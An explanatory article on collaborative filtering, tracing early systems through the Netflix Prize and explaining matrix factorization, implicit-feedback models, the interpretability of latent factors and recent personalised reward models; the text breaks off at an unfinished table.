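# Collaborative filtering and preferences users do not report: what the Netflix Prize shows

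## Recommender systems, ratings and the Netflix contest

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items for a user, such as films, songs, news articles, products or posts, by predicting how that user will respond to them. Companies use recommender systems mostly because their catalogues are too long for anyone to browse. Sill (2010) reports in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* that visitors to the Netflix website around 2010 could choose from more than 100,000 titles.

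One way to predict which films a user will like is to label each film by genre, director, length and so on, give the user a questionnaire about the same labels, and recommend the films that fit the answers. Collaborative filtering instead predicts a user's response to an item from the recorded responses of many users, without labels or a questionnaire. It relies on the premise that people who agreed before will probably agree again, which comes from *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994). A small invented table illustrates one of the paper's methods.

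| | Alien | Notting Hill | Heat | Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Ana has not seen *Fargo*. Each person's average rating is 3 on the three films that everyone has rated. Ben's ratings rise and fall with Ana's, so their correlation (a number from −1 to 1) is 1. Cleo's ratings move in exactly the opposite direction from Ana's, so their correlation is −1. Ben gave *Fargo* one star more than his average, which counts as +1 for Ana. Cleo gave it one star less than hers, which also counts as +1 because her tastes are the opposite of Ana's. The average of the two is +1, so the prediction for Ana is 3 + 1, or four stars.

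This arithmetic doesn't refer to crime, comedy or snow. If Ana had filled in a questionnaire, she might have ticked "science fiction", and *Fargo* would never have come up. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) make the same point in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* about the far larger systems they built: the methods work even for someone who knows nothing about the films' content.

Collaborative filtering cannot assess an item that nobody has rated. A sidebar by Philip E. Ross to the article by Bell and colleagues describes the opposite approach at Pandora, an internet radio service that paid musicians to score each of about 600,000 songs on features such as pace, rhythm and the singer's voice. Pandora could therefore compare a new song by an unknown band with others on the day it arrived.

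### From Tapestry to Ringo

The phrase "collaborative filtering" goes back to Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. In *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry*, Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992) used the phrase literally, to describe people helping each other filter their mail by recording their reactions to what they read. In one example, a reader wants the interesting messages from a busy Unix discussion group but has no time to read them all and doesn't know how to write a search that would find them. The reader does know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read the whole group and reply to the better messages, and so asks Tapestry for every message those three have replied to.

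Tapestry's users had to know whose judgement to rely on. GroupLens, which Resnick and colleagues built for the worldwide discussion boards called Usenet, removed that requirement. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and a server computed who tended to agree with whom and used this to fill in the blank cells of the table, much as in the example of Ana. Resnick and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their premise. An earlier study of five people reading newswire stories had found very small correlations between their tastes, and two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes. GroupLens therefore kept a separate table for each discussion group.

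At the MIT Media Lab, Shardanand and Maes applied the idea to music with Ringo, a system that ran by email (*Social Information Filtering*, 1995). Users rated artists from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") to 7 ("BOOM! One of my FAVORITE few"), as quoted in Library Futures' *With A Little Help From My Friends*. Ringo then found people with similar ratings and recommended the artists they liked. The MIT thesis on the system, *Social Information Filtering for Music Recommendation*, gives two reasons for avoiding descriptions of content: a computer must be able to parse items before it can describe them, and a filter that matches descriptions has no built-in way to find anything the user wasn't already looking for.

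### What users report and what they leave out

Recommender systems learn from two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is what users say about items when asked, such as stars or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what they do, such as playing a film, skipping a song or replying to a message. Even the early systems collected both. GroupLens logged how many seconds a reader spent on each article, though it did not use the figure, and Netflix kept a record of the films a customer ordered, whether or not the customer rated them. A single click can provide both kinds of feedback. When somebody gives *Titanic* two stars, the score is explicit feedback, and the choice to rate *Titanic* out of all the films on the site is implicit feedback.

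Economists make a related distinction between stated preference, what people say they want or like when asked, and revealed preference, what their choices are taken to show they want. But a choice doesn't always reflect the chooser's own taste. If an uncle rents *Shrek* for a visiting nephew, a system that treats the rental as a sign of the uncle's taste will keep recommending cartoons to him.

An unreported preference is one that the explicit record lacks or gets wrong. This can happen in four ways, the simplest being that nobody asked. If a sign-up form asks about genres but not length, a viewer who can't bear films over two hours has no way to report this, though they would answer at once if asked.

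Other people cannot describe their preferences. Someone might love *Fargo* and *The Royal Tenenbaums* but dislike most comedies, and be unable to explain what the two films have in common. The Tapestry reader likewise could recognise an interesting message on sight but could not write a search to find it.

Other people would rather not disclose their preferences. A man who enjoys teenage romances may not want the housemates who share his account to find out, and when the films are about religion, politics or sex, the consequences of being found out can be much worse than teasing. GroupLens let people rate under pseudonyms because, its designers wrote, some users would prefer that others not know what they read and like.

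Finally, people don't always watch what they say they like. A subscriber might say she loves foreign documentaries, but leave one on her list for two months while she watches a police series every evening. She isn't necessarily lying. She may like documentaries but lack the energy for them, or she may wish she were the sort of person who watched them, and we can't tell which from her viewing history.

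The distinction matters because inferring that the viewer hates long films only saves the system from asking, whereas inferring the man's taste for teenage romances gets around his refusal to report it.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented DVDs by mail. Customers picked films on its website and could rate anything they had seen from one to five stars. The company's recommender system, Cinematch, used those ratings to suggest what to rent next. Netflix wanted to improve it because customers who enjoyed their films kept their subscriptions. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, spent the Christmas holiday of 2005 trying to build a better system himself. "I didn't get anywhere," he later told Fortune. He then suggested a public contest.

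The Netflix Prize opened on 2 October 2006. Netflix (2006) offered one million dollars to whoever could predict customers' ratings at least 10% more accurately than Cinematch did from the same data, and a yearly Progress Prize of $50,000. To collect the money, winners had to explain publicly how their method worked. Contestants received 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 customers of 17,770 films and television titles, dating from 1998 to 2005. Each record held only a customer number, a title, a rating and a date. A table with a cell for every customer and title would have about 8.5 billion cells, of which the ratings filled roughly 1.2%. The average customer had rated some 200 titles, but many had rated 15 or fewer.

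Netflix held back the stars from about 2.8 million more ratings, the most recent ones from a subset of the same customers, and asked contestants to predict them. It split these ratings at random into a "quiz" part and a "test" part without revealing which rating belonged to which. Netflix posted quiz scores on a public leaderboard but kept test scores secret and used them to decide the prize, so that a team could not win by adjusting its predictions until its leaderboard score improved. It judged predictions against customers' own reports, the stars they had clicked.

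The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. A lower RMSE is better. If a system predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars for three films and the user gives them 5, 3 and 4, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares, 1, 0 and 4, average 1.67, so the RMSE is about 1.29, while the plain average of the gaps is 1. Because the gaps are squared, one large error raises RMSE more than several small errors that add up to the same amount.

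Predicting each film's average rating for every user scored 1.0540 on the quiz part, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch improved on this by a little under 10%, and the contest required a further improvement of about the same size.

| Predictions | Quiz RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average | 1.0540 | – |
| Cinematch, 2006 | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
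| Progress Prize winner, 2007 | 0.8712 | – |
| Progress Prize winner, 2008 | 0.8616 | – |
| Needed for the million dollars | 0.8563 | 0.8572 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, 2009 | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble, 2009 | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

Progress was fast at first, then slowed. One team beat Cinematch within a week. After a year BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, was 8.43% ahead of Cinematch and won the first Progress Prize, narrowly beating a rival at 8.38%. The remaining point and a half took almost two more years. Sill, a former hedge-fund analyst competing from his Chicago apartment, recalls weeks or months when the top of the leaderboard did not change. Teams found that they gained more by combining their predictions than by improving any one method, so they began to merge. BellKor joined BigChaos, a team of two Austrians, and together they won the 2008 Progress Prize.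 In 2009 they joined Pragmatic Theory, two men from Quebec with full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning.

On 26 June 2009 the merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the 10% mark, which under the rules gave everyone else thirty days to do better. Most of the other strong contenders, including Sill, combined into a group of about 30 people called The Ensemble. They kept the new name off the leaderboard until the second-to-last afternoon, when it appeared in first place. With about twenty minutes left in the contest, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos tied The Ensemble. According to Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire*, The Ensemble retook the lead by 0.0001 on the quiz part with about four minutes to go.

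The contest was judged on the secret test part rather than the quiz part, and there the two teams tied at 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06% over Cinematch. The rules favoured the earlier entry in a tie, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won, having submitted twenty minutes before The Ensemble. (Fortune's report gives 24 minutes, but according to Netflix's press release (2009), that is the time between the winning entry and the close of the contest.) Hastings presented the prize in New York on 21 September 2009, and Netflix announced a second contest the same day, which it later cancelled. According to figures that KDnuggets (2009) took from the company's blog, 5,169 teams had submitted 44,014 entries. The press release's figure of more than 40,000 teams presumably includes everyone who registered.

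### Three claims

Since then people have used the contest to support claims about much more than DVD rental. The most modest is that recommender systems find patterns in taste that users cannot describe. Matrix factorization, the best-known method of the contest, gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers learned from the ratings alone. Bell and colleagues suggest that some of these numbers correspond to "hard-to-describe concepts such as quirkiness", while others may mean nothing to a human reader. Users could have reported some other surprising patterns themselves. Sill found that fans of the sitcom *Friends* tend to dislike Stanley Kubrick's films, and a *Friends* fan could easily have told Netflix that *2001: A Space Odyssey* was dull if Netflix had asked.

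The next claim is that people's behaviour is a better guide to their preferences than what they report. In the contest, teams improved their predictions by looking at which films a customer had rated, regardless of how many stars the customer gave. Somebody who has rated many fantasy films will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*, even if those ratings were fairly low. A stronger version of the claim is that when people's words and actions conflict, a system should rely on their actions, and so recommend more police series to the subscriber with the unwatched documentary.

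Testing the boldest claim, that the system knows customers better than they know themselves, requires comparing its predictions with customers' own predictions of how much they will like particular films they haven't yet seen. A system could beat Cinematch by 10% and still predict less accurately than a customer who has read a film's description. Bell and colleagues come near the claim when they describe the hard part of Netflix's task as working out which movie a customer would enjoy, "if only the person would watch it".

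## How matrix factorization infers tastes nobody stated

Matrix factorization starts from the same kind of table as the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. It gives every customer and every film a list of numbers, typically between 20 and 100, and adjusts the lists until multiplying a customer's list by a film's list roughly reproduces the ratings already in the table. The same multiplication then predicts the missing ratings, without searching for customers who gave similar ratings.

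In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain the method they used in the contest as the BellKor team. Their prediction combines a baseline that leaves out personal taste with a product of factors meant to capture it.

### The baseline

Some customers rate almost everything highly, and some films please almost everyone. A system that ignored this would mistake a generous customer for a fan of every film they had seen. Koren and colleagues give the example of a customer called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating across all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, who is hard to please, usually gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. The baseline prediction is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. In symbols it is

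μ + bᵢ + bᵤ

where μ is the overall average, bᵢ is the film's offset (i for item) and bᵤ is the customer's offset (u for user).

These offsets matter a good deal on a five-star scale. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, report an average rating of 3.6 stars in the Netflix data. On average, customers' offsets were 0.32 stars above or below zero, and films' offsets were 0.43 stars above or below zero.

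An offset based on a handful of ratings could easily be due to chance. Koren and Bell describe a correction that adds up how far each of a film's ratings lies above or below the overall average, then divides the total by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings, each one star above average, gets an offset of 5/30, or about 0.17 stars. A film with 5,000 such ratings gets 5,000/5,025, or almost a full star.

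The baseline ranks films in the same order for everyone, so it can't recommend anything to Joe in particular. But it can separate the ratings that reveal something about his taste from those that don't. Four stars for *Titanic* would be about what the baseline predicts, whereas five stars would be 1.1 stars more than it predicts.

### The factors

Researchers call the numbers in the lists latent factors. To combine a film's list, q, with a customer's list, p, the system multiplies the first number in one by the first number in the other, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this the dot product and write it q · p. The full prediction is

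predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Suppose for simplicity that each list has only two numbers, (1.0, −0.5) for *Titanic* and (0.6, 0.4) for Joe. The product is 1.0 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.4, which raises the prediction from 3.9 to 4.3 stars. Joe's first number is positive, so he tends to rate films above their baseline when their first number is also positive, as it is for *Titanic*. He also likes films with a positive second number, but *Titanic* has a negative one, which lowers his predicted rating by 0.2 stars.

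Matrix factorization describes each film and each viewer with a list of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. A viewer might love *Fargo* and *The Royal Tenenbaums* without being able to explain what they have in common. If other customers who rate one of these films above its baseline tend to do the same with the other, the two films will end up with similar lists. The viewer's own high ratings then pull her list in the same direction, and the system predicts that she will like other films in that direction too. The system can therefore use a taste she couldn't have entered on a questionnaire, without having a name for it, though in this form it still needs her ratings.

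### Fitting the numbers to the ratings

Good lists should reproduce the known ratings closely, but lists that do so can still predict new ratings badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting. With 100 factors, describing the 100 million ratings in the Netflix table takes about 50 million numbers. If a customer has rated only 15 films, a hundred adjustable numbers can reproduce those ratings exactly in infinitely many ways, most of which would predict a sixteenth rating badly.

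Koren and colleagues guard against it with a penalty on large numbers, a technique called regularization. They look for the offsets and lists that make the following quantity as small as possible when added up over all the known ratings:

(r − μ − bᵢ − bᵤ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ(bᵢ² + bᵤ² + |qᵢ|² + |pᵤ|²)

Here r is the actual rating, and |q|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the list. The first part is the squared error, as in RMSE, and the second is the penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions of ratings they held back.

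The penalty keeps a customer's factors near zero unless the ratings provide enough evidence to move them. If a customer has no ratings, the factors are exactly zero and the prediction is just the baseline.

The sum leaves out the empty cells. Earlier systems used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that works only on a complete table, so they first had to fill the gaps with guesses. In the Netflix table, the guesses would have outnumbered the real ratings by more than eighty to one.

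Finding the minimum is awkward because the formula multiplies two sets of unknowns together. One method, stochastic gradient descent, became popular after Simon Funk described it online in December 2006, two months into the contest, under the title "Try This at Home". The program starts with rough values and goes through the ratings one at a time. For each rating it computes the error e, the actual rating minus the predicted one, and adjusts both lists a little:

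q ← q + γ(e × p − λq)

p ← p + γ(e × q − λp)

The step size γ controls how large each adjustment is. If Joe gives *Titanic* five stars and the prediction was 4.3, the error is 0.7. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.02, the film's first number becomes 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 1.0) = 1.04. The same calculation gives the other three numbers, always using the values from before the update.

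| | Before Joe's rating | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*'s factors, q | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.04, −0.471) |
| Joe's factors, p | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.669, 0.364) |
| Product of the factors | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Predicted rating | 4.30 | 4.42 |

The example holds the offsets fixed, but in practice the program adjusts them the same way. The prediction moves only part of the way to five stars because the lists also have to fit Joe's other ratings and other people's ratings of *Titanic*. Koren and Bell used a step size of only 0.005 on the Netflix data. Joe's rating changes the film's list as well as his own, so it slightly changes the system's predictions for everyone else.

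The other method, alternating least squares, holds all the films' lists fixed while it works out the best list for each customer, then holds the customers' lists fixed while it works out the films'. Each half of the problem has an exact solution. Suppose that each list has one number, and that Joe has rated two films whose numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, the first 1.1 stars above its baseline and the second 0.4 stars below. His best number is

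(1.0 × 1.1 + (−0.5) × (−0.4)) / (1.0² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.02) = 1.30 / 1.29

or about 1.01. The program repeats the two halves until the numbers settle. Koren and colleagues find gradient descent easier and faster in general. They prefer alternating least squares when many computers can share the work, since each customer's list can be solved separately, and when the data are behaviour rather than ratings.

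### Using the choice of films

The basic model learns only from the stars. An extension called SVD++ also uses the customer's choice of which films to rate. It gives each film a second list, y, for what the decision to rate it suggests about a customer. The model then describes a customer by p plus the sum of these lists for all the films they have rated, divided by the square root of the number of films, n:

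predicted rating = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · (pᵤ + (sum of the y lists) / √n)

If Joe has rated four films whose y lists add up to (0.4, −0.2), the model divides this sum by the square root of four to get (0.2, −0.1). It adds the result to his own list, (0.6, 0.4), which makes (0.8, 0.3). Multiplying this by the original list for *Titanic* gives 0.65 instead of 0.4, and the prediction rises to 4.55 stars. Dividing by the square root of the number of films rated keeps the numbers in the lists from becoming enormous for customers who have rated thousands of films.

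The extra lists improve accuracy because people don't pick films to rate at random. According to Koren and Bell, the lists help most with customers who have few ratings but plenty of recorded behaviour. A company can add more sets of lists for rentals or for pages a customer has browsed, and fitting the model determines how much each kind of behaviour counts. Koren and colleagues also show how to add lists for known attributes such as gender, age group, zip code and income.

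"Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems" points out that retailers can collect information on behaviour "regardless of the user's willingness to provide explicit ratings". A man who enjoys teenage romances could decline to rate any of them, and his rentals would still move his factors towards those films.

### Tastes that change

A customer who loves psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, and someone who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three. Koren and Bell therefore let the film's offset, the customer's offset and the customer's factors vary with time. They keep the film's factors fixed, on the grounds that films, unlike people, don't change.

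A film's popularity moves slowly, so it gets a new offset roughly every ten weeks. Customers are less steady. On any given day, a customer's offset is the sum of

- a lasting part, bᵤ;
- a gradual drift, which is a personal rate αᵤ multiplied by the number of days before or after the customer's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4;
- a part for that day alone.

The power of 0.4 slows the drift over time. The drift is 4 times the customer's personal rate 32 days after the average date, and 16 times that rate after 1,024 days, or nearly three years. A customer whose rate is −0.02 would give 0.08 stars less after 32 days and 0.32 stars less after 1,024. The model treats each of the customer's factors the same way, so particular tastes can drift or jump as well as general generosity.

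The model includes the one-day part because Koren and Bell noticed that a customer's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. They suggest this could reflect the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account.

Koren and Bell explain that a separate value for each day helps prediction by cleaning the old data, even though nobody can know the value for a future day. If Joe gives ten films five stars on one cheerful evening, the value for that day absorbs much of the excess, and his lasting numbers stay closer to what his other ratings suggest. The model cannot distinguish a cheerful Joe from his sister using the account. The correction works in either case, but this is a reason to be careful about calling the lasting numbers Joe's taste.

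### Learning from behaviour alone

Many services have no ratings to work with. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) adapted matrix factorization to a digital television service that recorded what people watched but did not collect ratings.

Viewing records are harder to interpret than star ratings. Someone who didn't watch a programme may have disliked it, never heard of it or been out that evening, and a programme recorded as watched may have played while the viewer was asleep. The amount of viewing doesn't measure how much someone likes a programme either, since a viewer may watch a favourite film once and a fairly good series every week. Hu and colleagues argue that the amount mainly indicates how confident we can be that the viewer likes the programme at all.

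They therefore turn each record into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times they watched it, counting a partial viewing as a fraction.

| What the viewer did | r | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70% of it once | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched it twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

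The program then looks for lists x for viewers and y for programmes that minimise

sum of confidence × (preference − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ(sum of all |xᵤ|² + sum of all |yᵢ|²)

The first sum now runs over every pair of viewer and programme, including programmes the viewer never watched, because without those the model would learn only from positive examples. The model treats not watching a programme as weak evidence of not wanting it, and an error on a programme the viewer watched twice counts 81 times as much as an equal error on one they never watched.

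With about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, there were some five billion pairs, too many to go through one by one. Hu and colleagues used alternating least squares with a shortcut. The best list for a viewer is

xᵤ = (YᵀCᵤY + λI)⁻¹YᵀCᵤpᵤ

where Y is the table of all the programmes' lists, Cᵤ holds the viewer's confidence values, pᵤ holds the viewer's preferences (all those ones and zeros) and I is the identity matrix. The slow part is YᵀCᵤY, but it equals YᵀY + Yᵀ(Cᵤ − I)Y. The program can compute YᵀY once for everybody. The remaining term involves only programmes the viewer has watched, because the confidence for all the others is exactly 1 and Cᵤ − I is zero there. The running time therefore grows with the 32 million viewing records rather than with the five billion pairs.

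The team made two further adjustments for television. Some digital recorders had logged hundreds of showings of one programme, so the team let confidence grow with the logarithm of the amount of viewing. They also discounted programmes that came on after the viewer had stopped changing channels. The third programme in a row counted half, and the fifth hardly at all.

Hu and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to four weeks of viewing and using it to rank all the programmes for each household. They then checked how high it had ranked the programmes each household watched the following week. They left out anything the household had already watched during the four weeks, since repeats are easy to predict. In the results, 0% means the top of the list, and a random order would average 50%.

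| Method | Average position of what people watched |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
| Similarity between programmes, without factors | 10.74% |
| 100 factors, amount watched treated as liking | 13.40% |
| 100 factors, watched or not, equal confidence | 10.49% |
| 100 factors, preference and confidence separate | 8.56% |
| 200 factors, preference and confidence separate | 8.35% |

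Popularity alone accounts for most of the improvement from 50% to 8%, without any information about the individual. Treating more viewing as more liking did worse than the simpler method without factors, so the viewing data were useful only once the researchers had considered what viewing meant. The test also measured what people went on to watch, not what they enjoyed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender should point people to things they would not otherwise have found, and that measuring this would require asking users. Accuracy was also not much higher for households that watched more television, perhaps because several people were sharing the set.

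In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that, with careful tuning, the method was still highly competitive on four benchmarks where earlier studies had reported poor results. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses it to test new ways of setting the confidence weights.

### What is a latent factor?

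Koren and colleagues plotted about thirty films on their two most important factors to see what the factors represented. The first axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The second ran from quirky independent films that critics admired, such as *Punch-Drunk Love*, to mainstream films such as *Armageddon* and *Runaway Bride*. *Kill Bill* was in the corner where the lowbrow and independent ends met, and *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle.

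The groupings are easy to recognise, and the program had no information about genre, cast or reviews. But the researchers chose which films to display and named the axes after seeing where those films fell. They don't report asking anyone else to label the chart, or checking whether the names predicted the positions of other films. Some neighbours on the chart are also odd, such as *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane*. The researchers' explanation is that both are admired classics by famous directors, and only a third factor separates them.

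Many different sets of axes give the same predictions, so the predictions don't show that customers judge films by how lowbrow and how quirky they are. We can picture each film and each customer as a point on a map. If we turn the grid lines, every point gets new coordinates, but no point moves relative to any other. Here are Joe and *Titanic* before and after a turn of 45 degrees.

| | Original axes | After the turn |
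|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*'s factors | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.061, 0.354) |
| Joe's factors | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.141, 0.707) |
| Product | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Sum of squares, *Titanic* | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sum of squares, Joe | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The prediction is still 4.3 stars. Rotation leaves the prediction unchanged for every customer, every film and any number of factors. If R is a rotation, then (Rq) · (Rp) = qᵀRᵀRp = q · p, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The errors therefore stay the same. Rotation doesn't change the sums of squares either, so the penalty also stays the same and the fit is exactly as good.

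On the original axes, Joe cares about both factors and somewhat more about the first. After the axes are rotated, he is nearly indifferent to the first factor and cares a lot about the second. No rating he could give would show which description is right. Running the program twice from different random starting values can produce differently rotated axes.

Analysts can choose the axes by a rule. For example, the first axis can be the direction in which the fitted ratings vary most, and the second the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. Everyone who applies this rule to the same fitted model will normally get the same axes. But the axes depend on the particular set of ratings used. If Netflix had had twice as many horror fans, the first axis might well have been different, even if Joe thought about films in the same way.

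Companies also use factors to measure how similar two films are, often by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. Stretching the axes changes these angles, though turning them doesn't. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, a paper from Netflix, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that stretching can make the measure meaningless.

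Suppose *Titanic* has the numbers (1.0, −0.5) and another film has (1.0, 0.5). The cosine between them is 0.6. If we double every film's first number and halve every customer's, their products stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosine rises to 0.88. If we instead halve the films' first numbers and double the customers', the cosine falls to 0. If we quarter the films' and quadruple the customers', it falls to −0.6. The cosine can therefore make the two films look similar or dissimilar without any change in the predictions.

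Whether the lists can be stretched arbitrarily depends on the penalty. In the model of Koren and colleagues, each list is penalized separately, which discourages stretching: doubling *Titanic*'s first number and halving Joe's would raise their combined sum of squares from 1.77 to 4.5. Steck and colleagues show that separate penalties of this kind make the cosines unique, but they leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. Another common penalty applies only to the products, so it does not limit stretching. In earlier experiments that they cite, this version predicted held-out data more accurately than the one with separate penalties, so a model can predict well even when the similarities between its lists are meaningless.

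Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training rather than the cosine. If the program forces every item's list to have length 1 during fitting, arbitrary stretching is no longer possible. This makes the angles more trustworthy, but the axes remain just as arbitrary because rotation doesn't change lengths.

Turning or stretching the axes changes neither the model's predictions nor the range of rating patterns it can produce. A model with 50 factors builds every customer's departures from the baseline by mixing 50 basic patterns. Different axes give 50 different basic patterns, but the set of all their possible mixtures, which mathematicians call a subspace, is the same. We can therefore say that a few dozen dimensions capture much of what is predictable about people's ratings, but not that "quirkiness" is one of the dimensions in Joe's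 head.

A name can still be useful if someone tests it. Critics could score films for quirkiness, and researchers could check whether any direction in the space predicts the scores for films they set aside. If one does, the ratings contain information about quirkiness, and that result doesn't depend on where the axes lie. Joe might still like the same films for another reason, such as their soundtracks.

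Hu and colleagues also explained recommendations without naming any factors, by rewriting each prediction as a sum of contributions from programmes the viewer had already watched. For one viewer, the main reasons for recommending *Spider-Man* included *Batman: The Series* and *Superman: The Series*, and the top five programmes accounted for 40% of the prediction. Rotating the factor axes does not change these contributions, and the viewer can check them against their own memory.

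### Fitting language models to individual people

Since 2025 researchers have used the same idea to adapt language models to individual users. Developers commonly train these models with a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and usually use one reward model for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the more popular answer disappoints almost half of them. They and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead give each person a short list of weights, have a neural network compute a matching list for each response from its text, and multiply the two to get that person's score. People only have to choose between pairs of responses, without explaining why. Bose and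 colleagues tested this on PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. With about four examples from each new user, their method predicted that user's other choices correctly 71% of the time, against 61% for a single shared model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, asked 28 volunteers to compare 15 pairs of responses each, and the volunteers then preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time. In another test, answers based on five such choices beat unpersonalised answers 76.7% of the time, against 61.9% for answers based on instructions that users had written for themselves, but a language model judged the answers instead of the users. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that their factorization isn't unique, and they had GPT-4 name the axes afterwards. *Personalized Alignment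 Revisited*, from May 2026, describes this structure as standard in personalisation research, and in November *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) extended it by separating the preferences that users share from those on which they differ.

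## What the contest results show

The Netflix Prize tested matrix factorization and other methods on ratings that contestants could not see. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explains that Netflix took each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for people who had rated under 18 films, and split these 4.2 million ratings at random into three parts. It published the ratings in one part, the "probe" set, so that teams could check their methods, and withheld those in the other two, the quiz and test sets. Using the latest ratings meant that teams had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, and taking about the same number from most customers kept those with thousands of ratings from dominating the score.

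Scores on the three sets are close but not interchangeable. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) reports that a method typically scores about 0.007 lower on the quiz set than on the probe set, because teams could add the probe ratings to their training data before predicting the quiz ratings. That difference matters because the winning quiz score fell by only 0.0096 between the first Progress Prize and the second.

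| Predictions | Probe RMSE | Quiz RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1.1296 | – | – |
| Each customer's average | 1.0688 | – | – |
| Each film's average | 1.0528 | 1.0540 | – |
| Film and customer offsets | 0.9841 | – | – |
| Offsets that change over time | – | 0.9605 | – |
| Changing offsets and personal rating scales | – | 0.9555 | – |
| Cinematch | – | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Changing offsets, rating scales and ratings per day | – | 0.9278 | – |
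| Plain matrix factorization, best result | – | 0.8985 | – |
| Best single model in Koren's report | – | 0.8762 | – |
| Winning blend | – | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |

The probe figures come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*. The plain factorization result comes from Rendle, Zhang and Koren, and the results for changing offsets and the best single model come from Koren. Other versions of this list can mislead, such as the lecture slides by Althoff (2021), which give the "Grand Prize" as 0.8563. That is the quiz score a team needed, not the score the winners got.

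### Rating habits and personal taste

Squared errors can be added and subtracted, so the improvement is easier to break into parts using them than using RMSE. Predicting the overall average for every rating gives a mean squared error of 1.1296², or 1.276. The winning blend reduced this to 0.732, about 57% of the original error.

Most of the winners' reduction in squared error had nothing to do with personal taste. Koren's baseline of changing offsets, with an adjustment for how widely each customer spread their ratings, accounts for two thirds of it. This baseline used no latent factors and scored 0.9555, almost as good as Cinematch.

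Communications of the ACM reported that Koren's work on how ratings change over time had much to do with reaching the 10% target. One of his models, a neighbourhood model, predicts a customer's rating of one film from their ratings of similar films. Allowing for time, partly by giving less weight to ratings made years apart, reduced its prediction error from 0.9002 to 0.8870.

The Pragmatic Theory team found a stranger improvement by counting how many films a customer had rated on the same day. Adding this number to the taste-free model lowered the error from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's. Koren's theory is that people who rate many films in one sitting are mostly remembering films they saw long ago. They remember a popular film if they loved it, but if they disliked it they have forgotten it and don't rate it. A notoriously bad film is one they remember if they hated it. A film's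 average rating can therefore differ on bulk-rating days even if nobody has changed their mind.

The benefit of the daily count mostly disappears once the model includes latent factors, presumably because the factors already indicate who is likely to be a fan. With 200 factors, Koren's model scored 0.8814 without the daily count and 0.8777 with it. The share of the improvement we attribute to taste therefore depends on the order in which we add the parts.

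| Source of the reduction in squared error | Daily count added before taste | Daily count added after taste |
|---|---|---|
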